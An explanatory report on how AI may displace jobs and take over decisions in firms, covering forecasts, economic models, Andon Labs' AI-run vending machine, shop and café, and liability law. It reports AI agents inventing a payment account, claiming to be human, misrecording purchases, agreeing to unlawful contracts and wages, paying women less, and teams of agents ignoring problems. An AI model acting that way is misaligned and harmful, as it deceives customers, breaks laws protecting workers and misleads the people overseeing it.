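### The Goldman Sachs estimates

The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects a much larger effect over the next decade. It forecasts that AI will displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, up from an earlier estimate of 6 to 7%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026).

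iProUP's *Goldman Sachs estima cuántos trabajadores serán reemplazados por la IA* reports that in past data, each percentage point of productivity growth from new technology raised job losses by a cumulative 0.5 to 0.6 points over the following two years. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. Multiplying the two gives 7.5 to 9%, so the headline figure of 9% is the top of the range. That figure depends on the 15% assumption being right and on AI destroying jobs at the same rate per unit of productivity as earlier technologies did.

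These are gross losses, which include people who find another job within weeks. Goldman expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year, and its economist Joseph Briggs argues that the economy could re-employ everyone displaced if it created jobs 5% faster.

All of this assumes the losses are spread evenly. Fifteen million over ten years would average 125,000 a month, while Goldman estimates that AI is now removing 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but the pace would clearly have to rise a lot. Goldman's historical work suggests it could rise suddenly, because firms have tended to automate during recessions. If half the losses came in a two-year downturn, AI would displace 3.75 million people a year, more than all causes together did in 2023 to 2025.

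Goldman also found, according to NDTV Profit, that workers displaced from AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay was about five weeks for workers aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger workers.

This complicates the idea that experience protects workers. Older employees in exposed occupations may be less likely to feel any effect while they keep their jobs, but worse off if they lose them. However, the comparison covers everyone who lost a job in an exposed occupation, whatever the reason, so it is evidence of an effect of AI only if the difference was smaller before AI arrived.

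Goldman examined 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, such as photo processors, proofreaders and filing clerks, and found that employment fell by an average of 25% in five years. Dismissals and resignations contributed more to that fall than reduced hiring did. Today's pattern of weak hiring and few dismissals differs, so it could be an early stage of such disruption or a milder kind of change.

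### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement on how AI might transform the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson of the Stanford payroll study organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026) and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

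The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It names large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. It calls for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such a change and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. It does not forecast job losses or propose a particular law. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed it but called it too weak because it sets no principle for governments to follow.

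The signature of Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, drew attention because he had long doubted that AI would raise productivity as much as Wall Street expected. He said he signed because AI needs to be redirected to benefit workers and society. He also told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the progress of AI agents around the start of 2026 had surprised him.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Acemoglu considers such predictions unrealistic, but he does think AI will be able to do about 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. Guggenheim presents this as a forecast of 10% job displacement, but Acemoglu was talking about what AI can do, and employers may keep people in jobs that a machine could do. He expects modest net job losses over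 the next five years, according to Financial Express' *Will AI trigger 'job apocalypse'?*.

### Four scenarios

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate how several possible futures would affect the US federal budget over 30 years, compared with official projections. They decline to say how likely any of these futures is.

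| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to existing income |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the richest fifth |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and owners in the richest fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

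The 2% fall would leave about 3 million people out of work at any one time. The Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs* (2026) compares this with the surge of Chinese imports in the early 2000s, which eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs and devastated many manufacturing towns. Job losses that are modest as a national percentage can therefore be disastrous for the places and occupations where they occur.

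Even in the table's last scenario, 94% of the workers in the official projections still have jobs after 30 years, so none of the scenarios resembles an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. The biggest change is in who gains, since workers receive none of the extra income.

### What the data can say about full automation

Present data show that AI has not yet made workers obsolete. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly everything, because most employees don't yet use today's tools, which still fail at much ordinary office work. Elmendorf told Harvard Gazette that the labour market effects seen so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five, ten or fifteen years. In the same article, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School blames much of the delay on clumsy implementation. Only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed,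 but he expects that to change as cheaper, more specialised agents arrive.

A calm labour market in 2026 doesn't rule out a sharp change later, since wages in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario rise slightly before they collapse.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set out modest, substantial and extreme paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by only about a tenth of a percentage point. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), they believe it could become clear within the next year or two which path the economy is on. One useful warning sign would be the hiring gap spreading from 23-year-olds to experienced workers, whose tacit knowledge seems to protect them now. The Stanford researchers update their figures every month, so such a spread should be visible fairly early.

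These studies measure employment, however, so none of them would detect a company that kept its staff but handed its decisions to AI agents.

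## Why would firms move decisions from people to AI?

Firms would move decisions to AI if it could use what only the people on the spot know today, and if the gain outweighed the drawback of having nobody to hold responsible. The first condition goes back to a dispute about central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planning board could ever have the information it needed to direct a whole economy. He was replying to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who believed that a board with enough information could do it. Much of the knowledge that matters is local and short-lived, such as which vehicles are about to travel half empty, and much of it is tacit, or hard to put into words. The people who have the knowledge should therefore make the decisions. Hayek added that even if all the facts reached the centre, no single mind could process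 them.

A head office faces the same two limits on a smaller scale. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens both limits, and they use a model of a firm to work out when this would move decisions to the head office.

### A headquarters and two managers

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. All three put in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as a manager's effort to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Whoever owns a café decides everything the contract leaves open. Under central control, headquarters owns both cafés, and under local control, each manager owns one.

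The three then divide the income by a rule called the Shapley value, which pays each the average of what he or she would add on joining the business, taken over every possible order of joining. Because the managers can't work together without headquarters, a manager who joins before headquarters can use only what she owns. This happens in three of the six possible orders. In one order she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two she joins last. Since people bear the full burden of their effort and keep only part of the gain, they do too little, and the better arrangement is the one that gives them more reason to try.

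The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, m, is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together, for example by combining their orders. Local autonomy, s, is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort that she could produce with her own café and no headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of her effort is worth $60 when she works with headquarters and one café, m is 2 and s is 0.2. Under central control she has no café of her own to fall back on, but her hour with headquarters is worth $120, and her sixth of that is $20. Under local control she gets a sixth of $60, which is $10, plus half of the $12 she could produce alone, which makes $16. (She also gets a third of whatever the hour adds when all three work together, but that is the same in both cases.) Headquarters has more reason to invest under central control too, because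 it owns more. Central control is therefore better whenever

m > 1 + 3s

which in this example means 2 against 1.6. The 3 appears because what she can do alone counts for a half and what she can do with headquarters counts for a sixth.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If s were 0.5, the right-hand side would be 2.5 and the condition would fail, but central control could still be better if headquarters' own investment mattered enough. In that case, the managers would have less reason to learn their trade under central control than if they owned the cafés.

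### When AI records what managers know

If Hayek's objection holds, local control is better, however large the coordination multiplier. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's knowledge, and she can't pass that knowledge on. When headquarters works with only one manager, it can then run only her café, even if it owns both. Owning the second café adds nothing, so her hour with headquarters is worth $60 again instead of $120. Central control therefore gives her $10, while local control still gives her $16.

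If AI can record the knowledge, headquarters can acquire it along with the café, and the original condition applies again.

| What a manager gets from an extra hour, apart from the third that never changes | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the manager has the knowledge | $10 | $16 |
| AI has recorded the knowledge | $20 | $16 |

The cafés and the gain from coordinating them are the same in both rows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI makes the situation in the second row more common. It turns paper archives into searchable records, learns skilled workers' habits from transcripts of what they do, and finds patterns that nobody could have listed, as in fraud detection. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office in Arkansas can now see this in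 its sales data.

It is unclear how much tacit knowledge firms have captured in this way. In the Stanford payroll data, tacit knowledge still seems to protect experienced workers, which suggests that AI has not yet absorbed most of it.

The limit on processing enters through a second version of the model, with n cafés of which headquarters can handle only h at a time. Central control is then better if

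m > (n/h) × (1 + s(n + 1)/(n − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same m and s as before, the condition holds only if headquarters can handle at least 61 cafés. A staff that can keep track of 30 falls well short. AI raises h because it can read a thousand pages at once and look up the rest when needed.

This second limit matters more for who decides. Recording a manager's knowledge, by itself, only moves her decisions to people at head office, who may treat AI as an adviser. But if central control is worthwhile only when head office handles more cafés than its staff can keep track of, the staff can't make those decisions themselves, though they can set the aims and look at the results.

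### Evidence that decisions have moved to the centre

The clearest examples are older than modern AI. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked and how much.

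Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large firms. The four biggest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Firms with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown much more in sales than in staff.

The market shares are weaker evidence than the two company histories because they show who owns the shops, not who makes the decisions in them. A large chain can leave its managers considerable freedom. Research on decisions inside firms is also mixed. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) cites work by Bloom and colleagues (2014) that linked better information technology to more decentralised decisions.

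### Forces in the other direction

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons some decisions would stay local. People still judge rare cases and other people's moods better than machines do. Even if AI made every decision, some would have to be made on site because signals take time to travel, which is why a trading program sits next to the exchange and a Mars rover has to steer itself. Privacy law can stop a firm from pooling its data, competition law can block mergers, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or physician. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves, though they acknowledge that local decision-making may work better in turbulent periods.

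In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb says he thinks AI could just as well spread decisions out. He observes that in a franchise much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work is already written down in a manual. If AI can record that tacit knowledge, a café owner may no longer need headquarters. She could forecast demand and manage stock with tools that only large companies used to have. Online platforms such as Shopify already provide logistics and payments to small sellers who make their own business decisions. Goldfarb also sees no reason why access to AI should stay limited to a few, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

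In the model's terms, Goldfarb describes a rise in local autonomy. If AI raised s from 0.2 to 0.4 and m stayed at 2, the right-hand side would rise to 2.2 and the condition for central control would no longer hold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards as well as inwards, but reply that central control still works better where coordination matters a great deal and managers can do little alone. Neither side has measured m or s for actual firms, so the question remains open. The answer probably differs between a supermarket chain, where stores share suppliers and lorries, and independent designers who share only a payment system.

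AI could make the decisions even in a decentralised economy. The café owner might keep the right to make every decision but accept the prices and orders that her software proposes.

### The case for fully automated firms

If AI could do everything a firm's staff can do, the firm might not have to choose between local knowledge and central control. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. He argues that people who ask how clever each system will be are missing the advantages of being digital.

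The most important reason is that AI can be copied. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't supervise 200,000 employees, but a company could make as many copies of an AI chief executive as its computers could run. The copies could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every change to the software and conduct every negotiation. Each would have the knowledge of someone doing the job and the aims of head office, so none would pursue interests of its own. A company could also copy a whole team that worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

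Copies of an AI could merge what they had learned. A human chief executive depends on summaries filtered by others, but a central AI could absorb what every copy had seen, including the tacit knowledge that Hayek thought could never leave the person who had it. The company could also spend far more on its most valuable decisions. Patel suggests spending $100 billion a year on computing for the chief executive's role alone, to work through rival strategies in parallel. A successful automated firm could also copy itself into a new industry, which human firms do badly because they can't copy their culture.

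Patel says he is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and his description assumes AI that can do nearly anything a person can.

A drawback of copying is that every copy has the same faults. If the original misjudges a type of customer, every branch will misjudge those customers in the same way, and a copy asked to check the decision may well approve it.

Many business delays also don't depend on how fast anyone thinks. Suppose a café chain spends four weeks planning a new menu and twelve weeks finding out whether customers like it. AI that planned instantly would only cut the cycle from sixteen weeks to twelve. Running many copies of the AI would help more, because a chain with 100 cafés could try 100 menus during the same twelve weeks. Copies would help much less with a decision the company can make only once, such as whether to buy a rival. They could simulate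 the purchase thousands of times, but the simulations would be only as good as the company's past experience of customers and regulators. Patel concedes something similar when he says that internal planning needs the slower test of profit and loss, and that a firm that grows too large may lose touch with its market.

A firm can, however, remove a delay caused by human approval. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026), a Google engineer describes how AI sped up software development so much that the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. If a program takes three days to write and one to review, the review takes a quarter of the total time, but this rises to nearly all of it once AI writes the program in an hour. As the rest of the work gets faster, a firm has more to gain from letting AI approve its own work too.

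In a footnote to his essay, Patel also expects conflicts of interest at the top of the firm to get worse, because the AI executives would have all the information about the business and the shareholders would have almost none.

### The cost of having nobody to sanction

A firm that replaces a manager with AI loses someone it can dismiss and a court can hold liable. Banerjee and Singh treat this loss as a cost. In their model a firm gives a post to AI only if

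cost of AI + penalty for its risks < cost of a person + penalty for that person's risks

AI can make errors, break regulations or damage the firm's reputation, and these risks matter more to firms that are more risk-averse. They argue that all three risks are greater in jobs where someone has to answer for the outcome, which are mostly senior, because nobody can punish an AI system. They conclude that people will keep the top jobs even where AI does the work more cheaply, and that middle managers may be the most exposed to replacement, since they cost more than junior staff and answer for less than executives.

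They illustrate this with an imaginary professional services firm of 341 people. The figures are in thousands of dollars a year, and a person's cost includes a small penalty for human error and turnover.

| Post | Person | AI before penalty | Penalty for AI's risks | AI in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 369 | 15 | 180 | 195 |
| Senior manager | 265 | 14 | 120 | 134 |
| Manager | 192 | 13 | 75 | 88 |
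| Junior manager | 139 | 12 | 45 | 57 |
| Analyst | 102 | 11 | 30 | 41 |

The example doesn't support the conclusion. AI is cheaper in every post, and the saving is largest at the top. The penalty for missing accountability would have to almost double there, to about $354,000, before a human chief executive was the cheaper choice. Banerjee and Singh keep people at the top by multiplying each saving by a number they assume for how feasible the replacement is, 0.25 for the chief executive and 1 for middle managers. Middle managers come out as the most exposed because of these numbers. The penalties are also assumed, so the example shows how missing accountability would add to the cost of using AI, but not by how much.

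That cost could also fall. Banerjee and Singh advise firms to reduce it by testing their systems, making them easier to audit and persuading regulators to settle who is liable. Each step would make AI a realistic option for more senior posts. But if courts made firms pay in full for whatever their AI agents did wrong, the cost would last as long as the agents made expensive mistakes. How far it falls therefore depends heavily on company law and on who is liable for an agent's acts.

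Even a lasting penalty might keep people in their jobs without leaving them in charge of decisions. In the model, a firm that must keep some people, but finds AI cheaper for everything, keeps exactly as many as the rules require. A real firm could go further and pay an executive well to sign the accounts and take the blame while AI agents made the decisions. In Bovens's terms, someone would still face the consequences, but that person might be unable to explain the decisions.

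### What firms report

Most of what firms have disclosed concerns software, where AI has taken over writing code much faster than making decisions. At Google, AI wrote 25% of new code in 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers there now supervise teams of agents. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta set some of its teams a similar target for the first half of 2026. Snap, which makes Snapchat, reached 65% and cut its hiring plans in the same month, so at Snap, at least, demand for workers fell while people still made the decisions.

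The most detailed account is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found that AI had not significantly accelerated the laboratory's research as a whole. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the report's figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still have to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. They also check every change before release, choose research directions and work out why training fails.

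The share of changes that engineers delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It would reach half in the spring of 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or around the start of 2028 if it kept growing by the same percentage. Two observations aren't enough to tell which is more likely. Software work is also unusually easy to delegate because a computer can test much of it automatically, and few decisions about staff or suppliers can be tested that way. In a trial by Anthropic, an AI made the key decisions for a small shop, with mixed results.

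Some of Patel's picture already exists in a modest form. The real Sundar Pichai uses AI to keep up with Google's internal discussions, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. This is one way to avoid depending on the filtered summaries that limit a chief executive. He also said in October that agents were working alongside Google's researchers, and that the company was "pretty far" from AI that fully improves itself.

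Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, was more optimistic a month later, saying that AI's help in building its successors was driving the laboratory's recent gains (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But he said Google would keep people overseeing the process, because more capable systems could escape human control. If Google does so, people there will keep making some decisions even after AI is good enough to make them, for as long as the company thinks human oversight is worth the delay.

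## How well do AI-run businesses work, and who is liable for them?

AI agents have run vending machines at a small profit, but they have not yet run a shop or a café profitably. The owners remain liable for what the agents do. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that has AI agents run real businesses to see what goes wrong.

### The vending machine

In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic let Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the model.

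The shop run by the AI agent lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and gave a 25% staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. For a while, it also claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent, but thought that better tools and better models would fix many of the faults.

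Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes newer models, software that showed the agent what each item had cost, and extra machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its quoted prices higher and delivery times longer, but realistic.

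Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so the business may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they had the same blind spots.

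People still approved every purchase because the agent had no way to pay. They also had to stop the agents from breaking the law. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. The shopkeeper agent also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. When the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried the system, reporters talked it into giving goods away and buying a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

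### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop selling books, candles, games and prints. It put its next agent, Luna, in charge and gave it a company card. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude models, designed the brand, chose the stock and commissioned a mural. It interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off and hired two full-time workers.

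After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Anthropic had billed Andon Labs about $20,000 for the use of its models, and the shop had taken about the same amount in sales, or roughly $130 a day. Luna had calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

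The shop probably lost more than the $40,000 missing from its budget. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI bill ($20,000) add up to $57,500. If the shop spent its $20,000 of sales as well as the $40,000, only $2,500 would remain for stock, decoration and two people's wages, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills separately.

Some of the losses came from Luna's decisions. It bought far too many candles, understaffed the shop at weekends, and charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) also reported that Luna paid women less than men.

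Luna was a lenient manager, to the point of neglect. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so for months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. (The German report counts 27 late arrivals without any warning, perhaps because it covers other workers or a longer period.) Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker still suited the job, and Luna recommended dismissal. Luna was still lenient when running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. When an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late in July, it recorded "no issue".

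Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, says the company's businesses run without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). That is roughly true of ordering candles, but people still made most decisions about staff.

| Decision at Andon Market | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Stock, prices, suppliers, shifts | Luna, mostly without approval |
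| Hiring | Luna chooses, but Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the pay |
| Pay when Luna cancels a shift | Andon Labs |
| Dismissal | Luna recommended it when prompted; Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |
| Problems Luna can't solve, such as a broken checkout | Luna refers them to its overseers, whom it calls the Board |
| Anything illegal or unethical | Andon Labs overrules Luna |

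The lab has used the last of these powers several times, according to etailment, because Luna overlooked labour law unless the workers noticed. A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff to violations.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini, and human baristas made the coffee. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor tables, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

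Mona was much worse at running the café day to day. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), it also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The lab blames the model's limited context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent can no longer take it into account.

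By May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though *The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) notes that much of the money had gone on setup costs. It was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the AI equal or exceed the takings.

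One reason, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), is that Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether in the summer after finding that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. That ended the waste, but people who came in for lunch walked out again. The display case was still empty in November, after Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI.

### How much the trials can show

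These are tiny businesses, and Andon Labs did not run an identical shop or café under a human manager for comparison. Many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first five months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. The AI cost about $4,000 a month, which is probably less than a human manager would cost in San Francisco, but the shop sold too little to pay for either.

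Publicity raises the shop's sales, and an ordinary gift shop with the same stock and prices would presumably sell less. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by Andon Market in Luna's name, concedes that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company behind it. On the other hand, Andon Labs lets some mistakes continue so that it can observe them, whereas a commercial owner would stop them after the first delivery of candles.

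The sponsor also pays for the losses, so the trials can't show how an agent would behave if its business could really fail. Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, and Luna has nothing to lose, although according to the same post Luna is responsible for the outcomes: "If this store fails, it's my failure".

Agents generally do better when the business is simpler. Petersson estimates that AI could already run a vending company, and might be about two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care, but he offers no calculation for these figures. He says an agent handles a single task well but is overwhelmed by a hundred at once. About 25 journalists at Fortune tested this by sending one agent their orders for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

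### Dividing the work among agents

A large firm could avoid overload by giving each agent a narrow job. Project Vend had some success with this when a third agent took over T-shirts and other custom goods. But teams of agents can be less safe than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) traced much of the difference on software and consulting tasks to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

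Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the rest to follow. Letting the agents discuss their work in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. This fits the vending trial, where a fixed procedure improved the business more clearly than a second agent with a more senior title did.

People who work alongside agents may pass on responsibility too. Fortune (2026) reports that employees felt able to shift accountability to AI tools that were presented as colleagues. A safety lead would not solve that problem, because it can make an agent look for faults, but somebody else still has to pay if the agent misses one.

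### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

A researcher at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be at fault if a customer of the café got food poisoning, according to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026). EU food law is fairly clear that the operator of a food business is responsible and must be a person or a company. Mona is neither, so the customer's claim would be against whoever operates the café.

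Contracts work in much the same way. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract even if no person knew about it. A company usually can't blame its software for misleading a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. People harmed in other ways may find it harder to recover their losses, because they often have to prove that someone was careless. The company may reply that it tested the agent properly and could not have foreseen the mistake.

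Which company is liable can greatly affect how much a claimant can recover. Andon Market is a subsidiary of a firm called Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns. A worker claiming unequal pay could sue Andon Labs, as the employer. A candle maker who had sold only to Andon Market could normally claim only against Andon Market's assets, unless a court disregarded the separation between the companies ("piercing the veil").

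### Why an AI can't be a director

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) sets out the American rules on who may run a corporation. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human, as do other states. Under the model law that many of them follow, shareholders can unanimously agree to do without a board, but they then control the company themselves. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director, and Germany's Stock Corporation Act allows only humans on a company's management board.

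An AI can still take part in a board's work. International Holding Company, a large firm in the United Arab Emirates, has an AI observer on its board. Human directors could also adopt whatever an AI proposed. The legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, whom Fagan cites, argues that a board that delegates decisions to AI must keep some power to overrule it, but the board might not use that power.

### A company without members

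The law professor Shawn Bayern has described a way to give an AI practical control of a company without making it a director. Someone founds a limited liability company, a flexible American type of business whose owners are called members. The founder signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which obliges it to do whatever a particular AI system decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving no members. If the company survives, the AI controls a business that can own property, hire staff and sue people, although the AI has no legal rights of its own.

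The law may not let a company without members survive. The uniform act for these companies dissolves one that has had no members for 90 consecutive days, which suggests that its drafters expected a company to lack members only temporarily. Fagan points out that this rule isn't mandatory, so a carefully worded agreement might avoid dissolution. He thinks a company without members is more likely to be lawful than a partnership without partners, but that existing law probably prohibits businesses with no human managers.

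The company would also depend on people who could refuse to deal with it, because it would need a bank, rented computers and a registered agent to receive legal papers. Bayern argues that banks could let whoever knows the passcode use an account, but the banks would have to agree to this. A court could freeze the account or order the owner of the computers to switch the system off. If the founder had kept some connection with the company, the court might make the founder pay.

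If the founder had cut every connection, there might be no one to punish. Suppose the company has $50,000 and its AI causes $1 million of damage. The victims might recover no more than $50,000, but the same could be true if an ordinary small company had caused the damage. The difference is that an ordinary company has owners who would lose their investment and managers who would probably lose their jobs, which gives them a reason to be careful beforehand that nobody has in a company without members.

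Fagan worries more about businesses whose owners nobody can trace. He imagines an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions and paying its bills after the record of its owner has disappeared. If the software runs on a large provider's servers, he would give ownership to the first person to gain access to it and take custody, and that person would then owe the tax. Where an agent isn't worth owning, governments or charities could pay a bounty to whoever captured it. Victims of any later harm would then have someone to sue. Earlier victims might get nothing, since few people would claim an agent that came with large debts.

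### Whether better machines make boards unnecessary

Fagan also argues that directors will have less and less to oversee, even in companies with known owners. His example is a company that sells automated tax advice using software that updates itself when the law changes. At first the board might need human specialists to check each update. Fagan thinks that once the software is better than the specialists, directors could fulfil their duty just by ensuring that it stays better, perhaps by checking that the latest version is installed.

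This is a reasonable argument about catching errors, since customers are better off without human checks that introduce more mistakes than they remove. But much of running a business consists of choosing between people's interests, which has no single right answer the way a sum does. Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models made more profit in Andon Labs' tests. A board that checked only whether its AI earned more than a human manager would therefore tend to choose a ruthless one. However capable the AI is, someone still has to decide how much profit to give up to treat staff decently.

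Courts and regulators also need someone to act against when a machine fails, however rarely that happens. If the tax software gave 10,000 clients the same wrong advice, they could still sue the company, and a regulator could fine it. Fagan accepts this, and says human managers and owners stay responsible as long as the link to them is traceable. But his standard would make it hard to hold any individual responsible. A director could answer that the software had a better record than any human specialist and that the latest version was installed. The company would pay compensation, but shareholders would have little reason to dismiss a director who had done everything the law required.

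## How far are governments handing decisions to AI?

Governments mostly use AI to prepare decisions. In the uses they have described publicly, an official usually still makes the final choice, but governments' plans go much further. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants AI agents to take over half of its federal government's work by 2028, and some advisers want agents to approve permits, pay benefits and adjust regulations on their own.

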